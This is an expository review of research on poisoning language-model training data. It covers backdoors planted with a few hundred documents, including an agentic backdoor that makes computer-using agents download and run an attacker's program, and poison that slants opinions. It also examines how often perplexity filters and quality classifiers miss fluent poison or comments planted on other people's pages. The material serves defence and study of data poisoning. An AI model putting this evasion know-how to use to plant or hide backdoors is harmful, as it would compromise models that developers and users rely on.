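In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, each containing several hundred tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary. This gibberish had a very high perplexity, and no person would mistake it for prose. The experiment therefore does not show that 250 normal-looking web pages can plant a backdoor, though it is easy to misread it that way.

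Zhang and colleagues had already drawn this distinction when they discussed filters. They thought a perplexity filter might detect their gibberish poison, but expected most filters to miss the poison that slanted opinions or leaked private instructions, because it was in ordinary English. They didn't test either prediction.

A defender therefore needs to know whether a few ordinary-looking documents can plant a backdoor. The language-switching experiment comes closer to answering this than the gibberish one, because its poison was real English text and a machine translation into German. But each poisoned document still contained an odd trigger phrase and changed language partway through.

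*Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors for other researchers to study. They put triggers inside otherwise natural English text, followed by a continuation in French or German. All three sizes of model learned to switch languages, and the larger ones did so more accurately. The developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each language and did not try a smaller number, so the experiment does not show how few would be enough.

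The closest test so far is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on FineWeb text, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agents download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Much of the poison was ordinary-looking prose, which was at least as effective as poisoned chat transcripts. The researchers tried both a rare string and a more ordinary piece of text as the trigger. They gave each model 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if the backdoor worked at least once.

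When about 500,000 poisoned documents made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, the largest model ran the program on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger and 10.5% with the rare one. Smaller amounts of poison had much less effect. For each case, the table gives the highest success rate after post-training among the triggers the team tried.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6B model, 15 billion tokens | 1.7B model, 40 billion tokens | 4B model, 100 billion tokens |
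|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The 250 ordinary-looking documents had no measurable effect, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result because the two experiments differed. Hu and colleagues planted a harder behaviour and measured it after full post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. The documents also differed in length, so their counts aren't directly comparable. The prose documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents.

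The bottom row of the table fits no simple rule. The same 50,000 poisoned documents produced success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, so their number alone can't explain the results. Neither can the share of poison, which falls steadily from left to right. Each figure comes from a single run, and chance differences between runs can be large. When the team trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with 0.1% poison, the attack's success rate with the rare trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

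None of these experiments shows a few hundred ordinary-looking documents planting a backdoor that survives post-training, but this is only slightly reassuring. With 0.1% poison and the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. Commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, so a defender can't assume that 250 documents would remain harmless at that scale.

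### Slanted opinions without a trigger

Some ordinary-looking poison works without a trigger. Graf and colleagues trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included short passages favouring one of two rival companies. They wrote 60 passages for each of three pairs of companies, then put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it favoured the chosen company in the name-swapping test described earlier. Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, close to the 50% that means no preference.

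In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison amounting to 0.001% of the tokens raised the score by 11.2 points, from 52.5% to 63.7%. A hundred times as much poison raised it by 19.0 points. After instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to answer requests, the gains shrank to 2.3 and 2.6 points.

The passages behind these figures were laid out as conversations between a user and an assistant, a format that Graf and colleagues acknowledge is easy to filter. They tested the most natural-looking version, which has no user or assistant labels, only with 0.1% poison. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version raised the score by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and lowered it by 0.3 points afterwards. In the smallest model, an increase of 9.0 points remained after tuning.

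There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that instruction tuning removes slanted opinions from large models. Zhang and colleagues found that opinions planted with 0.1% poison survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though their poison also imitated conversations. Larger models retained more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study but less of the slant in Graf and colleagues' study. These two studies differed in both the planted behaviour and the post-training, so they do not show which difference led to the opposite results.

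Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poison for a larger model. A reader can therefore rearrange some of their results by the approximate number of poisoned tokens.

| Model | Share of poison | Poisoned tokens | Rise in score before tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
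| 150M | 0.001% | 60,000 | 4.7 points |
| 260M | 0.001% | 104,000 | 6.5 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 1.3B | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |
| 150M | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 260M | 0.01% | 1,040,000 | 15.1 points |

The effect rises almost steadily with the number of poisoned tokens, even though models of very different sizes alternate in the table. On its own, the poison's share of the training data explains the effect less well, since a share of 0.001% produced shifts from 3.0 to 11.2 points. The experiment did not test number against share, and larger models may learn more from each passage. Still, the results suggest that the number of poisoned tokens matters for opinions too. Even small amounts of poison shifted the models slightly, with no sharp threshold like the one between 100 and 250 gibberish documents.

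The effect might be weaker in practice, because duplicate removal could leave fewer copies of each planted passage in a real corpus. The experiment used only 40 training passages for each pair of companies, so even at the lowest share, the largest model must have been trained on each one more than a hundred times. Graf and colleagues mixed these passages straight into the training data and estimated separately how much planted text survives curation.

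### How much a filter has to remove

If N poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, then (1 − r)N of them remain. A defender who wants no more than T to remain needs a recall of at least

r = 1 − T/N

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor, so T could be 100, for example.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed to leave 100 |
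|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% |

The defender doesn't know how many poisoned documents there are, and the required recall quickly approaches 100% as the number grows, so a recall of 60%, which seems achievable, may not be enough. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need near-perfect recall. The value of T is also uncertain because it comes from one simple behaviour, and a different one might need fewer documents or many more.

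An imperfect filter is still useful. A filter with 90% recall lets through one poisoned document in ten, so an attacker must get ten times as many into the crawl for the same effect. That matters if planting each document takes effort or risks discovery.

The formula can mislead if recall is averaged over different kinds of poison. Suppose the poison in a test set is half gibberish and half fluent prose, and a filter catches all of the gibberish and none of the prose. Its recall is 50%, so the formula predicts that 125 of 250 poisoned documents would remain. But one attacker's documents are likely to resemble each other, so either none or all 250 would remain. A defender needs to know the recall for each kind of poison.

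Whether an ordinary quality filter helps also depends on whether the attack relies on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. In the earlier example, a filter removed half of the 100 poisoned documents but 80% of the clean text, which raised the contamination rate. That filter makes the problem worse if the poison degrades the model overall, but it helps against a backdoor that depends on the number of documents, because only 50 poisoned ones remain. A severe quality filter can therefore give some protection against backdoors even if it removes a smaller share of the poison than of the clean text.

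False positives are another problem. At 1,000 tokens per document, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 1% would discard 2.6 million clean documents to catch at most 250 poisoned ones, so fewer than one in 10,000 discarded documents would be poisoned. For half of the discarded documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

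Developers already discard most of the text they crawl, so losing another 1% does little harm if the filter removes clean text more or less at random. It does more harm if the losses fall mainly on unusual but legitimate writing. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work warning that filtering rules can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

If a person had to confirm each case at one minute per document, checking the 2.6 million flagged documents would take about 43,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same filter would flag 150 million clean documents. If the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays near 250, finding them gets harder as the corpus grows.

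## What does a perplexity filter catch, and what does it miss?

A perplexity filter scores each document and discards those whose scores are too far from normal. Seo and colleagues tested a typical version on Dolma, an open corpus of web pages, code, books and papers. They trained a small reference model of 137 million parameters on three billion tokens picked at random from a 6.3-billion-token sample. They then split the whole sample into blocks of 512 tokens, scored each block with the model, and dropped those with the highest and lowest perplexity until half of the text remained.

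The whole process took 216 GPU hours, including 56 for scoring. At that rate, scoring a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would take roughly 140,000 GPU hours, or about six days on a thousand GPUs. A large developer could do that, so the computing time alone does not rule the method out.

Some developers remove only the samples with the highest perplexity, where garbled text ends up. Others also remove those with the lowest. In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) prepared code for further training of two existing models. They dropped the 5% of samples with the lowest perplexity, reasoning that the models had already learned such code, and the 5% with the highest, which tend to contain more errors. They filtered the data separately for each model because the same sample can have quite different perplexities under different models. For the same reason, comparing perplexities from different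 studies is of little use.

### One number per document

Perplexity filtering removes outliers using a single measurement. It is well designed in that its reference point is usually the median, which a few hundred planted documents among millions can hardly move, so the slow drift that ruined the network monitor does not threaten the cutoff. The poison might still affect the scores, because a reference model trained on a random half of the corpus has also trained on about half of the poison and may then assign lower perplexity to the other half. Seo and colleagues did not test this because they were looking for noise, not an adversary.

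Averaging over a whole document hides short anomalies. Suppose a text has a perplexity of 20, and someone replaces one typical word with a word the model gives a probability of one in a million. If each word is one token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity of a ten-word sentence rises to about 59. The perplexity of a 500-word article rises only to 20.4, a change too small for a filter with any practical threshold to detect.

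A more serious problem is that a ceiling on perplexity limits how strange a text can be but not what it teaches the model, which is what the defender wants to control. In the earlier example with 1,000 numbers, poison that passed the filter could move the mean only slightly, because the filter measured the same quantity the defender wanted to protect.

### Garbled text and inserted words

A perplexity filter catches random strings most easily. It would immediately flag the gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. It would also flag a less obvious kind of poison from *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), which planted secret responses in language models so that a dataset's owner could later prove that someone had trained on it. A search algorithm chose the poisoned tokens purely for their effect on the model, producing a string of unrelated word fragments.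 A quality classifier from Nvidia rated every poisoned sample as low quality. The team also computed the poison's perplexity and concluded that filtering by either quality or perplexity would easily remove it.

The reported perplexity is puzzling, however. Under a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the poison averaged 8.6 and never fell below 6.2. Taken literally, a perplexity of 8.6 is equivalent to choosing among fewer than nine equally likely words at each step. That is typical of fluent prose, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would keep the poison.

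The figure makes sense if it is the natural logarithm of perplexity. It would then correspond to a perplexity of about 5,400, and the minimum of 6.2 to about 490, which is plausible for disconnected fragments. Bouaziz and colleagues never mention a logarithm, so this is an inference, but it fits their conclusion. They also give no scores for clean text, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity filters succeed more clearly against pages that some website owners use to trap AI crawlers. The owners build an endless maze of these pages and fill them with text from a Markov generator, which picks each word using only the few words before it. The phrases sound plausible, but the sentences wander. When the team extracted the text from the HTML, only about 1% of the pages passed the filter. When they left the HTML in, 23% of the pages from one version of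 the generator passed and 68% from another, because the highly predictable tags lower a page's perplexity. A developer who uses a perplexity filter should therefore extract the text first.

Perplexity can also expose a single inserted word. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, defended text classifiers against backdoors whose triggers were words or sentences inserted into normal text. Their method leaves the training data alone. Instead, it cleans each input that a user gives to the finished model. If a sentence has a perplexity of p₀, and deleting word i changes this to pᵢ, the word's suspicion score is

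fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A word that does not belong makes the sentence harder to predict, so deleting it lowers the perplexity and gives that word a high score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, which a defender can set using clean sentences.

Across three datasets and five attacks, ONION lowered the attacks' success rate by 56 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on clean inputs by about one point. In a closer study of rare-word triggers in film reviews, it deleted 76% of the trigger words. It also deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean sentence, most of them ordinary rare words. In one review, the word "soccer" had a suspicion score of 86.9, as high as one of the real triggers, and in another the surname "Jagger" scored nearly as high. These deletions had little effect on the classifier, which could usually classify a review without the missing word.

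ONION compares a sentence's perplexity with and without each word, so the difficulty of a complicated sentence largely cancels out. But *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION failed on film reviews averaging 231 tokens, since deleting one token from a text that long barely changes its perplexity. Qi and colleagues themselves did not expect it to work well against triggers that consist of sentence structure or word choice rather than inserted words.

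A filter that scores whole documents does much worse on the same kind of poison. Zhang and colleagues ran 445 film reviews containing an inserted rare word, along with the clean originals, through a series of individual filters. The poisoned reviews survived only 3.4 percentage points less often than the originals, and the perplexity filter accounted for the entire difference. The three published text pipelines that the team reproduced have no perplexity filter, and the inserted word did not affect survival in them.

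Scoring chunks of a document is a compromise between scoring words and scoring whole documents. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a defence of this kind for texts that a model looks up while answering a question. It compares the perplexities of two chunks of the same text and flags the text if the difference is larger than in clean examples. This could reveal a garbled passage in a readable document, but it would miss poison in a document that is equally fluent throughout.

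### Poison that reads like the rest

A perplexity filter can miss poison even when much of it is clumsily written. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made a classifier misjudge film reviews that mentioned a chosen phrase. They used 50 poisoned training examples that never contained the phrase, so a defender could not find them by searching for it. Many of these examples were not fluent English. The team ranked 6,970 training examples by perplexity, and the 622 with the highest perplexity included only 18 of the 50. That is about four times as many as a random selection of that size would catch, but it misses nearly two-thirds of the poison, partly because many real reviewers write complicated sentences, which also have high perplexity.

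A closely related defence removes the examples that have the highest loss under a model trained on the suspect data. Loss here is the average negative log-probability of the tokens, which is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank examples identically if the same model scores the same tokens. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), removing the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss eliminated half of the poison. This worked because the poisoned examples either had wrong labels or came from a search for examples with high loss.

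The result also depended on how long the model had trained. Its loss was high on every example after too little training, but after too much it had learned the poison, so its loss was low on poisoned and clean examples alike. A defender who does not know which examples are poisoned has no obvious way to choose the right amount of training.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tried the same defence on a different kind of poison. Their poisoned examples, which made up 1% of 10,000 fine-tuning examples, taught a model to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group or topic, with an ordinary apology. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss eliminated 48% of the poison, while removing half at random would have eliminated about 50%. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to refuse during its safety training, so one more refusal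 was easy to predict.

*Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar failure for worked examples of reasoning, in a test with 100 poisoned and 100 clean samples. The four results in the table all concern fine-tuning data, which is much more uniform than a web crawl.

| Type of poison | Source | Poison removed | Clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, often not fluent | Wallace and colleagues | 36% | About 9% |
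| Mislabelled or high-loss instructions | *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* | 50% | About 6% |
| Ordinary refusals | Al Mamun and colleagues | 48% | About 50% |
| Reasoning examples | *Thought-Transfer* | 15% | 18% |

With the refusals and the reasoning examples, the filter removed a larger share of the clean data than of the poison, so the contamination rate rose slightly. The refusal experiment ended with 52 poisoned examples among 5,000, or 1.04% instead of 1%. The filter removed about half of the poison from both the instructions and the refusals, but discarded roughly eight times as much clean data with the refusals as with the instructions.

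Some poison is more predictable than the clean data around it. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the researchers generated biased answers to ordinary questions and scored them with a 27-billion-parameter model. The biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless answers in the same training set. One likely reason is that language models choose probable words more often than people do, so their text tends to be more predictable to other language models.

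Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence on web text. They collected text from a public service that feeds crawlers normal-sounding but deliberately wrong content. The text's median perplexity was 31, compared with 42 for the curated web text in FineWeb. It also had lower perplexity than FineWeb when the team scored both with two larger models. A filter that removes the text with the highest perplexity would therefore tend to keep the false text and discard the real text.

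In tests on retrieval, where a model looks up passages as it answers, a difference in average perplexity was not enough to separate planted passages from clean ones. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) reports that planted passages about general-knowledge questions had a mean perplexity of 12.2 and a standard deviation of 2.1, while clean passages had a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. A few extremely unpredictable passages can raise the clean mean a great deal, and many clean passages score close to the planted ones. Perplexity separated the two groups with a score of only 0.548, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did better on questions that require combining several facts, at 0.760, but a threshold strict enough to catch the planted passages would still have flagged many legitimate ones.

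### What a stricter threshold discards

A defender could lower the threshold to catch more poison. Zhang and colleagues report a median perplexity of 31 for the false text and 42 for the FineWeb text. Discarding everything above 31 would therefore remove half of the false text but more than half of the good text, so the contamination rate would rise. Any higher threshold would remove less than half of the false text.

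The loss would also be uneven. Code made up 13.4% of the Dolma corpus that Seo and colleagues filtered. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on a random half of the text and the other on the half that their perplexity filter kept. They scored both on a scale where random guessing gets zero. Filtering raised the average score across five kinds of ability from 5.78 to 8.22, but lowered the score for symbolic problems, such as arithmetic and simple algorithms, from 13.22 to 7.91. The fall was almost the same at 137 million parameters. The researchers suspect that filtering removed some of the small but useful portion of mathematics and code.

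This experiment removed text from both tails, so it does not show which tail the lost material came from. Perplexity filtering can still help when the corpus is mainly code. When the team repeated the experiment on such a corpus, the filter raised the larger model's average on symbolic tasks from 9.51 to 11.21, although the smaller model's average fell slightly. A filter that measures distance from the median penalises whatever is in the minority, as code is in a collection of web prose.

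Seo and colleagues showed this with Chinese text, using their own filter, which relies on word frequencies instead of perplexity and takes less compute. The filter marked 10% of documents as outliers. When they added Chinese equal to 1% of an English corpus, it marked nearly all of the Chinese. When they added more than 20%, it marked only about a tenth of the Chinese, no more than it would have by chance. The two kinds of filter often agree. When each discarded a tenth of the corpus, nearly half of the documents that the perplexity filter removed were also outliers by average word frequency.

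The researchers say that any such filter may discard valuable material, including technical papers with rare terminology and texts in minority languages. Dialect should be at similar risk, because its spellings and constructions are rare in most corpora, but none of these studies measured how much of it a perplexity filter removes. Such losses matter for security as well as fairness, because rare subjects already have few clean documents. If a filter removes some of those documents but misses fluent poison on the same subject, the poison makes up a larger share of the training data on that subject.

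Cutting more low-perplexity text can also remove good data. In financial question answering, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* found that the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter that removed the highest-perplexity passages missed all the planted ones. Removing the most predictable passages instead would mainly have discarded the most reliable legitimate texts.

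## How much poison gets through quality filters on web pages?

Many current pipelines rely less on perplexity than on a learned quality classifier, a small model that scores how much a page resembles good text. Developers prefer classifiers because they lead to better language models. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared seven ways of selecting pages from the same pool by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each selection. The models scored 27.5 with only simple rules, 29.0 with a perplexity filter added and 30.2 with the best learned classifier, on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. A classifier might also catch more poison, because it can weigh thousands of features of a page while perplexity is a single number.

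### How a classifier learns what good text looks like

Li and colleagues trained their classifier on about 400,000 documents to tell examples of good text from a random sample of web pages that had passed the simple rules. Each group made up half of the training set. The team kept the 10% of pages that scored most like the good text. Together with the earlier stages, this cut a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, a corpus called DCLM-Baseline.

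The good examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations and readers vote on the answers, and from a collection of instructions and replies that *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as synthetic. "Quality" here means whatever raises test scores. When Li and colleagues instead used Wikipedia, whose editors check facts, as the source of good examples, a larger model's score fell from 41.0 to 35.7. They also found that human judgements of quality helped little in choosing training data.

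The classifier uses only the words on a page and the pairs of neighbouring words. A page of 500 words has about 1,000 of these in total. Inserting "not" into one sentence reverses its meaning, but this adds only one word and replaces one pair with two others, so the score can hardly change.

Other developers train a classifier on ratings, as Penedo and colleagues did with a language model's scores for educational value. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) applies the same method to German. A large language model rated 500,000 pages for coherence, information value and educational quality, but not for accuracy, and three small models learned to reproduce the three ratings.

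The large model rates only some of the pages because rating them all would take too much computation. *MiniCPM4* (2025) estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens takes about 6,000 GPU hours with a classifier built on a small language model, and under 1,000 hours on a server with 80 ordinary processors with a classifier based on words. Asking a model with 70 billion parameters about each page would take far more computation than either.

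### Why the score follows style

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a classifier measures. If it separates the two sets of examples as well as possible, its score for a page x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / [ p_good(x) + p_crawl(x) ]

where p_good(x) is the probability of that page among the good examples and p_crawl(x) its probability in the ordinary crawl. A page nine times as likely among the good examples scores 0.9. An ideal classifier could mark down a false page, since false claims should be rarer in good text. A real one has only features such as word pairs, and by those a true page and a false page in the same style are nearly identical.

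The formula also gives a page a higher score for being unlike the crawl, whether or not it is typical of the good examples. This explains why models trained on the highest-scoring pages were sometimes worse at predicting the good examples themselves, even though they did better on tests. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is mainly useful for removing bad pages in bulk.

They also tested whether the classifier score measures quality. When they damaged text by shuffling the words of some documents, models trained on less damaged text were mostly better even at predicting more damaged text. Pages grouped by classifier score showed no such pattern. The researchers think the score is closer to a measure of style or subject.

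A more direct test is to change a page's style and keep its content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of an encyclopaedia while preserving the information. Average scores rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points, on a scale of about 0 to 5, under all three classifiers they tried. Between 5% and 7% of pages went from failing to passing. Because the rewriting was automatic, some content probably changed too, and the researchers call their figures approximate.

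The problem comes partly from the ratings used to train the classifiers. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked students to rate 100 pages by the same written criteria the language model had used, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average. The pages were those whose scores had changed most in the first experiment, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave higher scores to factually reliable news. They rebuilt the filter, which favoured pages resembling books, Wikipedia and popular web articles, and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rated reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with so many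 articles a large difference would have shown. However, the fact-checkers rated outlets rather than individual articles, and unreliable outlets also publish true stories.

The same filter's scores depended little on how well people wrote. On essays from an English exam, the topic predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did. Essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience.

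### Planted comments on other people's pages

In the tests described so far, the tested text filled the whole page. Much of what outsiders can add to the web is a short passage on someone else's page, and the filter scores the passage and the page together. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a passage would reach a training corpus. In saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, they replaced existing reader comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3, and put nothing on live websites.

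| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 0.034 |
| The planted comment is still there after text extraction | 0.719 |
| The page passes the filters | 0.055 |
| All three | About 0.0013, or 0.13% |

The 5.5% in the third row is the product of three pass rates. The counting rules passed 28.8% of the pages, the English checks passed 40.4% of those, and the learned quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. Duplicate removal made no difference. The classifier is the only stage that judges quality in any broad sense, and it removed about half of the pages that reached it, a smaller share than the English checks removed.

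Nearly all of this filtering would have happened without the planted text. Pages with their natural comments passed at 7.2%, and Graf and colleagues do not consider the difference from the 5.5% for poisoned pages significant. If the difference is real, filtering would lower the share of poisoned pages among pages with comments by about a quarter. That is a small effect for a process that removes more than nine pages in ten. It is small because a 37-word comment makes up less than 4% of a 1,000-word page, so whether the page passes depends mostly on the rest of the text.

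Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. But the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents left after filtering. Since the filters also remove most other pages, the affected share of the finished corpus would be higher than 0.13%.

But that assumes an attacker who reaches every page with comments, which no real attacker would. Moderation and spam protection would stop many attempts, and the researchers say they may have overestimated how many pages are open to outsiders. They tested one published pipeline, and companies with their own crawlers and filters may get quite different results.

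Advertisements are also outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. Most slots were empty because Common Crawl saves a page before a browser fills them. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most advertisements appeared inside separate frames that text extraction cannot reach, and the little text outside those frames did not come from advertisers. The way web pages are built therefore kept out all advertisers' text, whatever its wording, while a chain of filters that examined wording passed planted comments nearly as often as natural ones.

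### Fluent text and code with deliberate errors

The comments in that experiment were too short to affect a page's score much. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested whole documents with deliberate errors. They collected 2,000 responses from the public service mentioned above, which feeds crawlers normal-sounding but wrong text and computer code.

Three annotators first checked by hand whether the material was defective. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of 164 code samples and 69.6% of 158 text samples. The code defects included calls to functions that do not exist, wrong uses of real functions and broken logic. The annotators agreed closely, so the defects were plain enough for a careful reader to see.

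The code then went through the published pipeline for StarCoder2, a model trained to write programs. The pipeline kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. Almost all the poisoned code was grammatically valid, and it referred to missing software packages less often than a curated collection of real code did. Of the audited samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. This experiment assumes that the code would reach public repositories, because StarCoder2's training data comes from those and not from web crawls.

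Results for text depended heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues reproduced three pipelines, including the one for C4, an older public corpus. The table gives the share of documents each pipeline kept.

| Documents | DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the poisoning service | 0.1% | 13.0% | 50.8% |
| Unfiltered crawl, all languages | 0.2% | 8.7% | 15.3% |
| Unfiltered crawl, English pages only | – | 33.2% | 46.8% |
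| Real technical documentation | 0.2% | 0.3% | 55.3% |

The poisoned text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary crawled pages did, because it is in English and most of those pages are not. Compared with clean English pages, it passed C4's filters slightly more often and FineWeb's less than half as often.

The filters removed this text for the wrong reason. Most of the service's text imitates technical documentation, and a single counting rule, meant to catch pages full of numbers and symbols, accounts for 97.2% of the removals. FineWeb removed even more of the real documentation, keeping 0.3% of it compared with 1.6% of the poisoned text in the same genre. FineWeb kept 27 of the audited text samples, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that the proportion rose, but there is no sign that filtering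 lowered it.

DCLM-Baseline let through only 0.1% of the poison, but it also kept only 1.2% of pages that FineWeb had already accepted. When Zhang and colleagues gave the poisoned text straight to the pipeline's learned classifier, 42.6% scored above the threshold for keeping, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl, so the classifier does not explain the low figure. Penedo and colleagues' educational classifier also gave the poisoned text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb pages, 1.21 against 1.14. Text that imitates explanations resembles both the good examples used to train the first classifier and the educational writing that the second is meant to detect.

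The classifier can also give high scores to pages that no person would call good. It scored 89.7% of the pages from one crawler trap above the threshold, though they contain only titles, metadata and links. In the full pipeline, the language check and the counting rules removed all of these pages before they reached the classifier. A learned classifier seems to need crude rules to run before it, because it has learned to sort pages that have already passed them.

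The service's errors might be too mild to affect a model, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one on them to find out. They also ran the same filters on three published sets of poison that earlier researchers had shown to work. One was the set of film reviews described earlier, and the other two were meant to corrupt code suggestions and to undo a model's safety training. In every comparison, the pass rates of the poisoned documents and their clean originals differed by no more than 6.4 percentage points. In some cases the poisoned documents passed more often, partly because the poison had replaced a brief refusal with a full, fluent answer.

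Limited evidence from a real corpus suggests that these reproduced pipelines give realistic rates. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from the poisoning service and two crawler traps. One of the traps had been online early enough for its pages to appear in FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues' copy of the FineWeb pipeline kept 3.0% of that trap's archived pages. One crawl had captured 34 of those pages, so about one should have survived. They searched FineWeb's documents from that crawl and found exactly one, a page of rambling machine-made text that FineWeb's language filter had rated English with 98.5% confidence.

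### Discarding most of the web discards poison too

On this evidence, quality filters barely distinguish poison from clean text of the same kind. They would therefore be of little use to the defenders that Koh and colleagues studied, because those defenders discarded only 5% of their data and needed the rest.

A developer who filters the web can tolerate far more waste. Mohri and colleagues applied the DCLM-Baseline filters to a sample of Common Crawl, and 2.1% of the tokens remained. If 250 poisoned documents passed at that rate, about five would be left. The poisoned share of the corpus would be unchanged, but the drop from 250 to five could defeat a backdoor that depends on the number of poisoned documents. False positives also matter less, because a process that discards 98% of its input anyway doesn't need the million-to-one precision that a dedicated poison detector would.

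This protection weakens when poison scores better than the average page. If 250 poisoned documents reached the DCLM-Baseline classifier and passed at the 42.6% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured, about 107 would remain. At the 11.2% rate for ordinary English pages, only 28 would. At the higher rate, the classifier removes more than half of the poisoned documents, but their share of the English text rises almost fourfold. Nobody has tested whether 107 such documents would be enough to do harm.

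Code gets almost no thinning. A pipeline that keeps 95% of real files and 93.6% of poisoned ones would leave 234 out of 250.

Developers can also undo some of the reduction in poison if they repeat their highest-scoring pages in training, as the Reflection team does. It is unclear whether repeating one poisoned page has as much effect as adding a second one.

When quality filters discard good text, they also disadvantage the people who wrote it. Gururangan and colleagues used their copy of the GPT-3 filter to score articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from rural schools scored lower than those from urban ones, even after the researchers controlled for local house prices and parents' education. FineWeb's filters also removed nearly all real technical documentation.

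### What happens if developers loosen their filters

All of this protection is a by-product of strict filtering, which developers use because it gives better models for a given amount of computing. They may filter less strictly in the future, because a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens is small for the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion tokens. Developers could get more data by lowering the quality threshold. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that lowering the minimum educational score for FineWeb pages from 3 to 2 raises the total from 1.3 to 5.4 trillion tokens.

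In the experiment described earlier, Mohri and colleagues found that larger models eventually did best on unfiltered text. With a sample of 670 million tokens, this was true of models with 330 million parameters or more. Larger samples required more computing before unfiltered text came out ahead. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample before the unfiltered text worked better than a moderately filtered version, and about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens.

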